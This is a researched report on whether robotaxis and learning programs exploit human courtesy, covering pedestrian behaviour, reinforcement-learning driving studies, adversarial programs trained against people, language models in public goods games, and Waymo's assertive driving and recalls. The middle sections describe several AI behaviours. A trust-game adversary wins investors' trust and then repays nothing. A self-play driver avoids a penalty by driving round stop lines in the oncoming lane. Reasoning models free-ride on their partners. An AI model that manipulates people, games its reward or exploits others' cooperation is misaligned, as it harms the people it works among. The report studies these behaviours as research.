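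*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a commentary in Changing Lanes, claims that pedestrians in Phoenix are starting to learn that robotaxis will not insist on their right of way. It offers no counts, and its opening scene of a grinning man strolling in front of a Waymo is imaginary. If many people were stepping out recklessly, we might expect more injuries. But in Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, summarised in GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025), its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. However, as with close cut-ins by drivers, quick braking could be preventing injuries even if pedestrians have become bolder.

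The evidence fits the prediction that some people become bolder when they are sure a vehicle will stop, but not the stronger prediction that pedestrians will take over the streets.

### Why pedestrians may have held back so far

The best-supported explanation is probably that people are unsure whether the cars will stop. In the virtual street, people crossed much less often when they could not be sure of the driver. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people, 20 of whom were unsure whether automated vehicles had detected them.

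Pedestrians have some reason to doubt that automated vehicles will always stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that did not stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. He took one step into the road and waited to see what the car would do. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo said its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward movement, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't. The cars might have stopped if Fowler had kept walking, but finding out would have been dangerous. MotorBiscuit reports that Waymo has also made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive", so people have even less reason to assume that they will always give way.

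Frightening incidents add to the doubt even when nobody is hurt. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, Maxwell (2026) reports that a San Francisco father said a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter after she fell on a crossing. Waymo said the car would not have hit her.

Robotaxis are also still a small part of traffic. Lorinc reports that Waymo has about a tenth of San Francisco's ride-hailing market, and its share of all vehicles must be much smaller. A pedestrian crossing a two-way street needs traffic to stop in both directions. Even if a tenth of all cars were robotaxis, spread evenly, the next car in each direction would be a robotaxi only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If half of all cars were robotaxis, this would happen 25% of the time.

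Human drivers behind a robotaxi could also affect whether pedestrians cross in front of it. On a narrow street, a stopped robotaxi blocks the cars behind it, which protects the person crossing. Where there is room to pass, an impatient driver can swing round it towards someone they cannot see, so even a pedestrian who trusts the robotaxi completely may wait.

Habit probably explains some of the caution in Greenwich. Hulse suggests that people who met an unfamiliar pod fell back on the usual rule of moving aside for a motor vehicle. That habit may weaken as automated vehicles become familiar, but it could last a long time if people still have to move aside for human-driven cars.

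The police officer in the virtual street deterred people, but the law is a less convincing explanation for why pedestrians wait in some places where robotaxis operate. Changing Lanes notes that several American places have decriminalised jaywalking, including Virginia in 2020, Denver and California in 2023 and New York City in 2024. Californians who still wait for robotaxis probably don't do so mainly for fear of a fine.

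Most of these reasons could weaken. Fleets are growing, and good safety results like those from IIHS may persuade more people that the cars will stop. If people hold back because they doubt this, they could become bolder without caring any less about other road users.

### Is it bad if pedestrians become bolder?

Changing Lanes argues that if people learn they can always make a robotaxi stop, passengers can no longer rely on arriving on time, and buses, deliveries and ambulances get stuck in the same traffic. The delays may also put people off robotaxis, which the piece predicts would make cities less safe because the vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Slower traffic could make streets more pleasant to live on, according to the piece, but the delays would accumulate until they caused gridlock. These are predictions, and the piece does not estimate how many interruptions a street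 could handle.

Others think pedestrians are regaining a freedom to cross the street that they should never have lost. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Waymo Problem* argues that the car industry invented the idea of jaywalking in the 1920s to shift the blame for crashes onto the people its cars hit. On this view, the old arrangement was never fair, since pedestrians gave way because they could be killed. A car that reliably stops removes that threat, so traffic faces delays that drivers used to avoid by frightening people.

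The two sides disagree partly about what each road user is entitled to. That entitlement also determines whether a delay counts as a cost under the four-part test. Fowler points out that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians at crossings, so their entitlement is clear there. Stepping out between crossings is harder to judge, because abolishing the fine for jaywalking does not by itself give pedestrians priority, but people who think streets should belong to walkers would say they ought to have it.

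The harm from bolder crossing also depends on the traffic, so the same act can be reasonable on a quiet street but inconsiderate on a busy one. Suppose a pedestrian saves 20 seconds by stepping out, and each car that has to stop loses eight. If the only car is a robotaxi with one passenger, the net saving is 12 seconds. If five more cars with one person each are queuing behind it, the six people in the cars lose 48 seconds in total, 28 more than the pedestrian saves.

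Even supporters of pedestrian priority have reason to worry about safety. Seven of the people interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues said automated vehicles could be hard to recognise, for instance because mapping cars also carry sensors. A pedestrian used to stepping out in front of robotaxis might step out in front of a mapping car whose human driver is not paying attention.

Hulse raises the opposite concern, that pedestrians may give up too much. Encountering one pod barely inconvenienced people in Greenwich, but someone who had to move aside for pod after pod would notice. Some people might ride in the pods to get priority and lose the exercise they got from walking, and others might avoid the area.

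## How does a learning agent come to exploit people who cooperate?

So far the machine has mostly been the side that gives way. Software can also become the exploiter when engineers let it learn from its own results, even if nobody programs it to push in. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards according to rules its designers chose, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward in total.

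Such a program is likely to learn to exploit people if four conditions hold:

1. It earns reward for its own progress.
2. People reliably accommodate it.
3. Their losses cost it nothing.
4. They do not retaliate later.

These conditions concern what training produces, whereas the four-part test classifies a particular act.

### What a program learns at a merge

Suppose an automated car is learning to merge into slow traffic. If it pushes in and the driver behind brakes, it saves 4 seconds. If the driver does not brake, the car has to abandon the attempt or risk a collision, which the designers score as a loss of 20 seconds. Waiting scores zero. If *p* is the chance that the driver brakes, pushing in earns on average:

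4*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 24*p* − 20

Pushing in gains time on average when *p*, the probability that the other driver brakes, is above 20/24, or about 83%. It gains an average of 2.8 seconds if 95% of drivers brake and loses an average of 0.8 seconds if 80% do.

The program can learn to push in without the formula or any notion of courtesy. In 100 attempts among drivers who brake 95% of the time, it would save 4 seconds 95 times and lose 20 seconds five times, for a net gain of 280 seconds, so training would make it push in more often. Among drivers who brake 80% of the time, the same program with the same reward would learn to wait, because they brake too rarely for pushing in to save time overall.

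As in the game of chicken, a harsher penalty raises the share of drivers who must brake for pushing in to be worthwhile. But if 95% of drivers braked, pushing in would still be worthwhile even if the penalty were tripled to 60 seconds.

Better prediction can let a program gain from exploiting cautious drivers even where the average driver brakes too rarely to make pushing in worthwhile. Suppose half of all drivers brake 99% of the time and the other half 61%, for an average of 80%. A program that cannot tell them apart should wait, but one that can, perhaps from how much room each driver leaves, should push in front of the cautious half. It would gain 3.76 seconds each time, and the most considerate drivers would bear all the delay it causes.

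The last two conditions fit into the same calculation. At a braking rate of 95%, a penalty of more than 2.8 seconds per attempt would make waiting the better choice for the program. The designers could penalize it for the delay it causes, or drivers could refuse it gaps later on.

### Planning around a driver's reaction

A program can also find such moves by planning ahead, if it has a model of how drivers react. Earlier planners often predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. The planner in *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) accounts for how its own actions change what the other driver does. It predicts the driver's response to each possible sequence of actions, adds up the reward the car would collect, and picks the sequence with the highest total. If it predicts that a driver will slow down when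 the car nudges into their lane, it may choose to nudge in, because the slower driver leaves a gap.

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses this method and acknowledges that a car maximising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. The method assumes that the car moves first and the person responds, which gives the car the stronger position in a game of chicken. Each car calculates its effect on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, so its plan leaves out any braking it causes further back in the queue.

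Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner on people in a driving simulator and reported that it could change the drivers' behavior as planned. This supports the assumption that people accommodate such a car, but drivers in a simulator cannot get hurt, and the study examined the car's influence on people rather than what they lost by it.

Two later planners ran only in simulation. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the automated car brakes in front of a faster driver, who then changes lane. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) applies a similar idea at a junction, to try to change a driver's intention without making the encounter less safe.

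A car can influence a driver without exploiting them. The 2023 planner steers the faster driver towards the widest gap in the next lane, which may save that driver time. But a reward that counts only the car's own progress does not distinguish helpful from harmful influence. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that game-theoretic planning was starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposed that cars also count the inconvenience they cause others, which is the idea behind the courtesy weight.

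### Driving software that learns from copies of itself

Engineers can train driving software in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody. In self-play, every simulated car runs a copy of the same program, so they all improve together. *SPACeR* (2025) says self-play can produce robust driving, but warns that reward-maximising programs may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

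In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their program one point for reaching its destination and deducted one for colliding or leaving the road. Another driver's delay had no effect on the score. Rewards counted for less the later they came, so the program did better by arriving sooner. After the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving, it drove very fast and went through narrow gaps, finishing each short scene in 3.8 seconds on average.

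The researchers also trained versions that drew on a small amount of recorded driving, in one case only 30 minutes. They fitted a model to imitate the recordings, then penalised the program for straying from that model's behaviour. In example videos, these versions left more distance to the vehicle ahead, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. These versions took an average of 6.4 seconds per scene. With 30 minutes of recordings, the program caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenes, compared with 2.1% for the program trained by self-play alone.

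But the surrounding traffic in these tests replayed recorded journeys, so the drivers could not react to the program's car. A program that relied on them to brake would crash rather than save time. The tests suggest that pure self-play produces reckless driving around people, but they cannot measure how much such a program would gain from real drivers' courtesy.

Some of the courtesy that the program learned may have come from Waymo's software rather than from people. Cornelisse and colleagues used the path of the recording car in each scene of Waymo's public dataset, and Alhuraish and colleagues treated the recording cars in that dataset as self-driving. Imitation also leaves the original incentive in place, because the reward still ignores other people's delays and the penalty for unusual driving only counteracts that incentive.

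In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving program on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any recorded driving. They rewarded it for making progress and keeping to the lane, and penalized it for collisions and running red lights, but gave it no reward for yielding. They tested it in 63 scenes where it drove both a car on a main road and a car coming from a side road with a give-way line. The main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenes, and no cars collided. Hiding the line from the program changed which car yielded in only one scene, so priority seems to have had almost no effect.

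Sisask and colleagues conclude that their programs rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. A side-road car that goes first saves time by delaying the main-road car, and it can do this safely because the main-road car makes room. But the side-road car yielded in the remaining 41% of scenes, so this looks more like a different convention about who goes first than one-sided exploitation. The side-road car would still benefit from human drivers' caution if those on the main road braked whenever it pulled out.

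The program's behaviour at pedestrian crossings probably has a different cause. It received no reward for letting anyone cross. It stopped for people waiting to cross in 39% of scenes. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of scenes. It cannot have learned to count on pedestrians to jump back, because the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted, so the second condition for learning exploitation was not met.

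The same program also ran stop signs in CARLA, a driving simulator in which other software controlled the surrounding cars. The researchers watched recordings of 117 of these violations. In 62%, the program had nobody to yield to, as in a harmless rolling stop. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. At some red lights, it had also learned to drive round the stop line in the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty for crossing the line.

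### Programs trained to profit from real people

Trial-and-error training takes far more attempts than people have time for, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a neural network to predict the choices of people who had played a game. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against that network, and then had the adversary play against new people online.

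One of their games was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to return, so the person needed a third of the tripled sum back to break even. To collect training data, the researchers had 232 people play with a partner that repaid random amounts. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment.

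Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings and another to make both sides' total earnings as equal as possible. The first, which played against 209 people, began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once it had gained people's trust, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than the fair adversary, which played against 155 people and left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings.

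Both adversaries were trained with the same method, so their different rewards explain why they treated people differently. The fair adversary's reward depended on the investor's earnings as well as its own. Because the first and third conditions both changed, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Another of their experiments shows how closely such a program can adapt to people's habits. In each trial, people chose between two squares, and the adversary had to assign 25 rewards to each square over the task. By placing rewards on one square mostly when people were unlikely to choose it, the adversary led 157 people to pick the other square 70% of the time. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm instead of human data got the network that imitated people to pick the intended square only 58% of the time.

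### When the same partners meet again

In the trust game, the adversary paid back nothing in the last round, when investors could no longer respond. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) varied the chance that players would have another round in which to respond. They had 1,847 people play ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. After every round, the match had a 40%, 55% or 85% chance of continuing, depending on the group. Two cooperators earned 90 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator earned nothing.

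Some participants played against each other. Others played against a program that imitated people's recorded choices, or against a reinforcement learner that had trained against the imitator to maximise its own earnings. The researchers told participants which kind of partner they had.

Suppose the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. If each round has an 85% chance of being followed by another, a match lasts 6.7 rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns an average of 600 points, while defecting throughout earns 120 in the first round and 40 in each later one, or about 347 in total. If the chance of another round is 40%, the match lasts 1.7 rounds on average, and cooperating earns 150 points against 147 for defecting. That small advantage is hardly worth the risk that the partner defects first. A theory that includes this risk predicts cooperation only when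 the chance of another round is above 58%.

The learner behaved as the theory predicts, although nobody had built the theory into it. It always opened by cooperating when the chance was 85% and never did at 40% or 55%. The table gives the average points earned.

| Chance of another round | People playing each other | People playing the learner | The learner | The imitator, playing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
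| 40% | 57.2 | 37.1 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| 55% | 61.4 | 37.4 | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| 85% | 69.6 | 87.4 | 56.1 | 63.4 |

In the shorter matches, the learner earned more than its human partners, and Blonski and colleagues conclude that it exploited their intention to cooperate. But it gained little by maximising profit. It earned one point more than the imitator when the chance of another round was 40%, and less than the imitator in the other two cases.

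People's wariness probably explains this. Across the two shorter kinds of match, excluding the first three matches, people opened with cooperation 47% of the time when playing another person, 28% when playing the imitator and 9% when playing the learner. In the first match, more than half of the participants had opened with cooperation against every kind of partner. The learner had trained on the choices of people playing each other, so its training data did not include this wariness. A driving program trained on today's traffic could face the same problem if drivers later recognised it and stopped making room.

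In the longer matches, people exploited the learner instead. It learned to open with cooperation and averaged 56 points, while its human partners averaged 87. This resembles the machine penalty in the one-shot games.

### Extortion and costly punishment

People who withhold cooperation can end up worse off, so a self-interested person might put up with an unfair partner. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with extortion strategies, which make cooperation the partner's most profitable choice but take the larger share of the gains. In the experiment, 60 students each played 60 rounds with one of four programs, without knowing that their partner was a program. The programs followed fixed rules and did not learn.

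The most extortionate program began by defecting and never cooperated immediately after its partner defected. After its partner cooperated, it cooperated 69% of the time if it had just cooperated too, and 54% of the time if it had just defected. The most generous program began by cooperating, always cooperated after its partner cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after its partner defected.

Both extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but they averaged only about 20 euro cents a round. The two generous programs averaged about 24, although they earned less than their own partners. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 68% with the generous ones. Someone who reduced their cooperation with the most extortionate program by 10% lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said that a concern for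 equality had affected their decisions, although some may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating would earn them more.

A learner that compared its total earnings under each strategy would therefore have an incentive to become generous with these people, but one rewarded for earning more than its partner would have an incentive to extort them.

Experiments between people suggest when extortion pays despite resistance:

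- In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, it paid only with an added bonus of €10, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted.
- In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where the more powerful player could have a partner replaced, extortioners in that position earned 27.1 cents and non-extortioners 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned only 16.1.
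- D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. Elsewhere, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

A pushy car avoids most of this resistance in traffic. The drivers it delays are unlikely to meet it again, and they risk a crash if they refuse to brake, rather than the loss of a few cents. Like the player who could replace a partner, the car gets new partners, but it meets them at every merge without needing any power to replace the old ones.

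### Language models as free-riders

Language models bring habits from their training into a game instead of learning it over thousands of rounds. Several experiments have tested whether those habits include free-riding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them in a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets only 50 back from that contribution.

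Li and Shirado gave each model 100 one-shot trials. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

| Developer | Ordinary model contributed | Reasoning model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking) | 99% | 93% |

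When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 reasoning steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. They call this "calculated greed", a phrase from earlier research in which people who decided quickly cooperated more. Reasoning does not always have a large effect. Claude still contributed in 93% of trials when it reasoned, and DeepSeek's V3 seldom contributed even without reasoning.

GPT-4o and o1 then played ten rounds in groups of four, with no human players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But groups of only o1 earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o. In the mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, which reduced what o1 could take, while o1 contributed somewhat more.

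In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let groups of seven agents choose each round whether to join an institution whose members could punish or reward each other. An agent counted as a free-rider if it contributed at most a quarter of its tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode 69% and 51% of the time, while the four ordinary models never did. OpenAI's o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30% at high.

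Free-riding did not benefit agents in these groups, because there was little cooperation to exploit. Agents running o1-mini averaged 39.8 tokens a round, about the same as the 40 they would have received if nobody had contributed, while GPT-4o agents averaged 48.1. No people took part, and the human figures that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give for comparison come from an older experiment.

Studies from 2026 also lack human participants. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) had groups of ten language-model agents play a public goods game, and *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) placed small open models in changing networks. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested models in such games too. None of these results shows that a language model would free-ride on people. GPT-5.2, a newer model, seldom defected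 first against the people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment.

The experiment by Mutzner and colleagues put real people in groups with free-riding bots, but the bots followed a script. In that game, if three people each contribute 40 of their 100 tokens, a bot that contributes nothing ends the round with 145 tokens and each person with 105. A learning program in the bot's position would keep earning more by free-riding, because nobody could identify it and its partners did not noticeably reduce their contributions.

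### Which conditions matter with real people?

Retaliation is the best-supported check on exploitation. Hilbe and colleagues showed that people will give up money to resist an unfair partner, which makes extortion less profitable than generosity. But the programs in their study could not learn from the losses. Blonski and colleagues trained a program that did adjust to the prospect of retaliation, but it learned from simulated human players before it met real ones. No experiment in this report let a program keep learning while the people it exploited fought back.

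Dezfouli and colleagues provide direct evidence from people that a program's reward affects whether it exploits them. Whether people accommodate the program also matters, but the evidence for this is less direct. Blonski and colleagues' learner gained little once people were wary of it, but nobody retrained it on the wary players to see whether it would change.

No study with people has isolated the effect of penalizing a program for other people's losses. The driving simulations don't isolate it either, because Cornelisse and colleagues made their program more considerate by having it imitate recorded driving, not by changing how much it was penalized for delaying others. A clearer test would be to train two driving programs that differ only in whether they are penalized for the delays they cause, then have both merge in front of people in linked simulators.

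Simulations support the prediction that all four conditions occur together in driving, but it has not been confirmed on the road. The experiments with real people used small sums of money, and none of the self-play programs drove among people who could brake, refuse a gap or remember the car. We would need evidence from the road to know whether commercial robotaxis have learned to push in.

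## Have commercial robotaxis started to exploit human courtesy?

The best-documented case is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Its early cars were so cautious that other drivers went ahead of them, and the company has since deliberately made them more assertive. Residents have complained about some of the assertive driving, but few of the incidents clearly depended on another road user giving way.

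### From Google's four-way stops to Waymo's polite years

At a four-way stop, drivers are supposed to go in order of arrival, but many creep forward to claim a turn. The New York Times reported in 2015 that a Google car had got stuck at a four-way stop during a 2009 test because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept edging forward.

*IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011) describes a conference talk by Sebastian Thrun, who guided the project, and Chris Urmson, its technical lead. By then, the engineers had programmed the car to yield at a four-way junction according to the rules of the road, then move forward a little if other drivers did not yield in return. Urmson said the car could not drive in the real world without this kind of programming.

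Google engineers also thought that people took advantage of cautious cars. *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) quotes Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that fixed problems found in road tests, as saying that the cars had to be "not aggressive - but assertive". If a car always yields, he said, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day". On freeways, Google's cars kept a shorter following distance than some training manuals recommend, to discourage drivers from cutting in. Following closely and inching forward at a four-way stop both defend the car's own space or turn, so they are assertiveness rather than exploitation, although the shorter distance leaves less room to stop.

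A car can also fail by expecting too little courtesy. Techdirt's *Self-Driving Cars Have Twice The Accidents* (2015) quotes an account of an automated Cadillac that had to cross three lanes of traffic within 150 yards. It detected the other vehicles but could not rely on their drivers to make room, so the person supervising it took over. Driving in dense traffic therefore normally involves expecting others to cooperate, which is the first condition of the four-part test.

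The cars' caution caused trouble for other people too. ITPro's *Google driverless car pulled over by police* reported that police in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google car because they thought it was driving dangerously slowly, though it had broken no law. Fortune (2015) reported that in 12 of the 16 minor crashes involving Google's cars, a human driver had rear-ended the Google car. Urmson called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be", and Google was teaching them to cut corners and creep at stop signs as people do. In Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015), the researcher Brandon Schoettle asked how much engineers would let cars break the law if they programmed them not to follow it.

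Despite these efforts, Waymo's cars continued to drive politely for years. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said in WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that a Waymo would always let a human driver go first if they reached a four-way stop together. However, Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, said in Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* (2024) that the cars might nudge forward at a junction to signal that they were about to turn.

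### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, December 2025) reported that the cars' behavior had changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

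One passenger's experience supports him. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown. She once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. By late 2025, she found that Waymos got around as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars more closely than a person would.

Yielding too often can also be inconsiderate to the people behind. Suppose a robotaxi at a four-way stop lets another car go out of turn, which takes four seconds. The other driver saves at most four seconds. If three cars are queuing behind the robotaxi, the four vehicles lose 16 seconds in total.

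Ludwick's argument justifies a car taking its own turn, but not someone else's. Waymo also has a commercial reason to prefer assertive cars, because shorter trips please passengers and leave time for more trips. So the company could overestimate how much assertiveness helps traffic, especially if it measures its own cars' delays better than the delays they cause others.

### Three ways to produce the change

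Software can become more assertive in at least three ways:

- **Imitation.** A program trained on recordings of human driving picks up local habits, including creeping forward and rolling through stop signs. It should also pick up people's courtesy.
- **Tuning.** Engineers can increase the penalty for delay or for blocking traffic. If they leave out delays to the people who have to brake, they create the incentive to exploit described in the previous section.
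- **Explicit rules.** Engineers can specify what the car should do in a particular situation, as Google did at four-way stops.

A robotaxi would behave differently in traffic depending on how it was trained or programmed. If it learned by imitation, it should drive more like people, both in how often it pushes ahead and in how often it lets others in. If it was tuned to reduce delay, it should push ahead most where people reliably brake. If it was given an explicit rule, its behaviour should change only in the situations the rule covers.

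In Bindley's report, Ludwick explained the aim and the reason but not the method. He said that the software is designed to respect the rules of the road but that these can conflict. His one example sounds like a rule. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line to get past. The behaviour was not entirely new, since Fortune had ten years earlier described Google's cars edging over double yellow lines to get round parked cars.

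Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, and the person supervising it can choose how assertively it drives. In 2021, Tesla offered three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, which differed in how closely the car followed others and how readily it changed lanes. The software could also roll through stop signs.

Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 to remove the rolling stops, but left the profiles in place. According to its recall report to NHTSA, the software could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. When the software worked as intended, nobody was there to give way, so these stops broke the law without exploiting anyone.

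In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. It also contacted Tesla about a faster driving profile called Mad Max. These actions concern traffic violations and safety, and do not set a limit on how much an automated car may take advantage of other drivers' courtesy.

### Which incidents relied on other people giving way?

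The table applies the four-part test to each of the main incidents involving Waymo's cars to assess whether the car relied on others to put themselves at a disadvantage by giving way.

| What the Waymo did | Effect on other people | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated once a pedestrian had passed in front of it | Startled the pedestrian | Abrupt, but not exploitation |
| Went out of turn at a four-way stop | May have delayed a driver on the cross street | Possible exploitation |
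| Made an illegal U-turn | None reported | Rule-breaking |
| Passed stopped school buses | Put children at risk | Rule-breaking, with reliance on others unknown |
| Tried to pass a police traffic break | Made officers block its path | Probably misreading |
| Entered closed freeway lanes | Put workers at risk | Probably misreading |

The pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, was on a crossing, and he told Bindley that the car began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. He guessed correctly that Waymo had made its software more aggressive. But the car had waited for him, and by then he did not have to do anything more to let it through. It would have been closer to exploitation if the car had started to move while he was still in front of it, so that he hurried out of the way.

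The strongest candidate for exploitation is a case at a four-way stop. Bindley reports that a Waymo in San Francisco's Pacific Heights avoided waiting its turn by setting off together with the car in the next lane. Any driver waiting on the cross street had to let both cars through. However, the other car was already blocking the junction, so the Waymo may not have added any delay. It is also unclear from the report whether the Waymo would have stopped if a driver on the cross street had started to move. WHRO describes another recent change, in which Waymos go first after arriving first, but this is assertiveness rather than exploitation.

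Seconds later, the same Waymo changed lanes without signalling. Another driver saw two Waymos change lanes in formation in a tunnel. Either manoeuvre could force another driver to brake, but nobody reported that it did. In San Bruno, police officers pulled over a Waymo after watching it make a U-turn beneath a no-U-turn sign, and an operator apologised through the car's speaker. (The officers could not issue a ticket at the time, but California's rules now allow citations for driverless cars, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).) The U-turn was illegal, but the officers did not report that it made anyone slow down.

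Waymo openly defends crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck, and this manoeuvre could be more relevant because it puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic. If the car waits for a long enough gap, no other driver has to adjust. If it pulls out because it predicts that an approaching driver will slow down, it relies on that driver's cooperation, and the test would apply. Ludwick's description does not include how large a gap the software requires.

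The school-bus cases are more serious for safety. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles into whether they were still passing stopped school buses after a late-2025 software update meant to prevent this. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo had declared the fix installed. The cars may have failed to recognise the situation or to apply the right rule. But a car could also have recognised the bus and driven past because it predicted that the children would stay on the kerb, even if it would have braked had one stepped out. It would then have made children wait when they were entitled to cross. The public accounts do not describe the software's predictions, so they cannot rule this out.

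Incident reports, like shared videos, over-represent surprising behaviour, and Waymo's cars had driven 100 million driverless miles by the time Bindley's article appeared. Some accounts are also second-hand. One San Francisco resident said a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a stop, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

### The police traffic break and California's freeway restriction

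The most widely seen incident happened on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area on 6 November 2026. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic so that workers can clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other traffic. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

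Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, offers a more likely explanation for the incident than the queue-jumping it resembles. People who see a patrol car zigzagging with its lights on usually work out that they should stay behind it, even if they have never seen a traffic break before, but driving software does not always interpret such a novel situation correctly. The car did change its behaviour when an officer refused to let it through, but almost any car that avoids collisions will stop when another vehicle blocks it, so this does not show that it had relied on the police to yield.

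On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV's main reason was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety", but it also cited the traffic break. In one case, three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that this happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

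Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and was restarting them by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). After the November order, it also suspended them in its freeway markets outside California: Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere, and so did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

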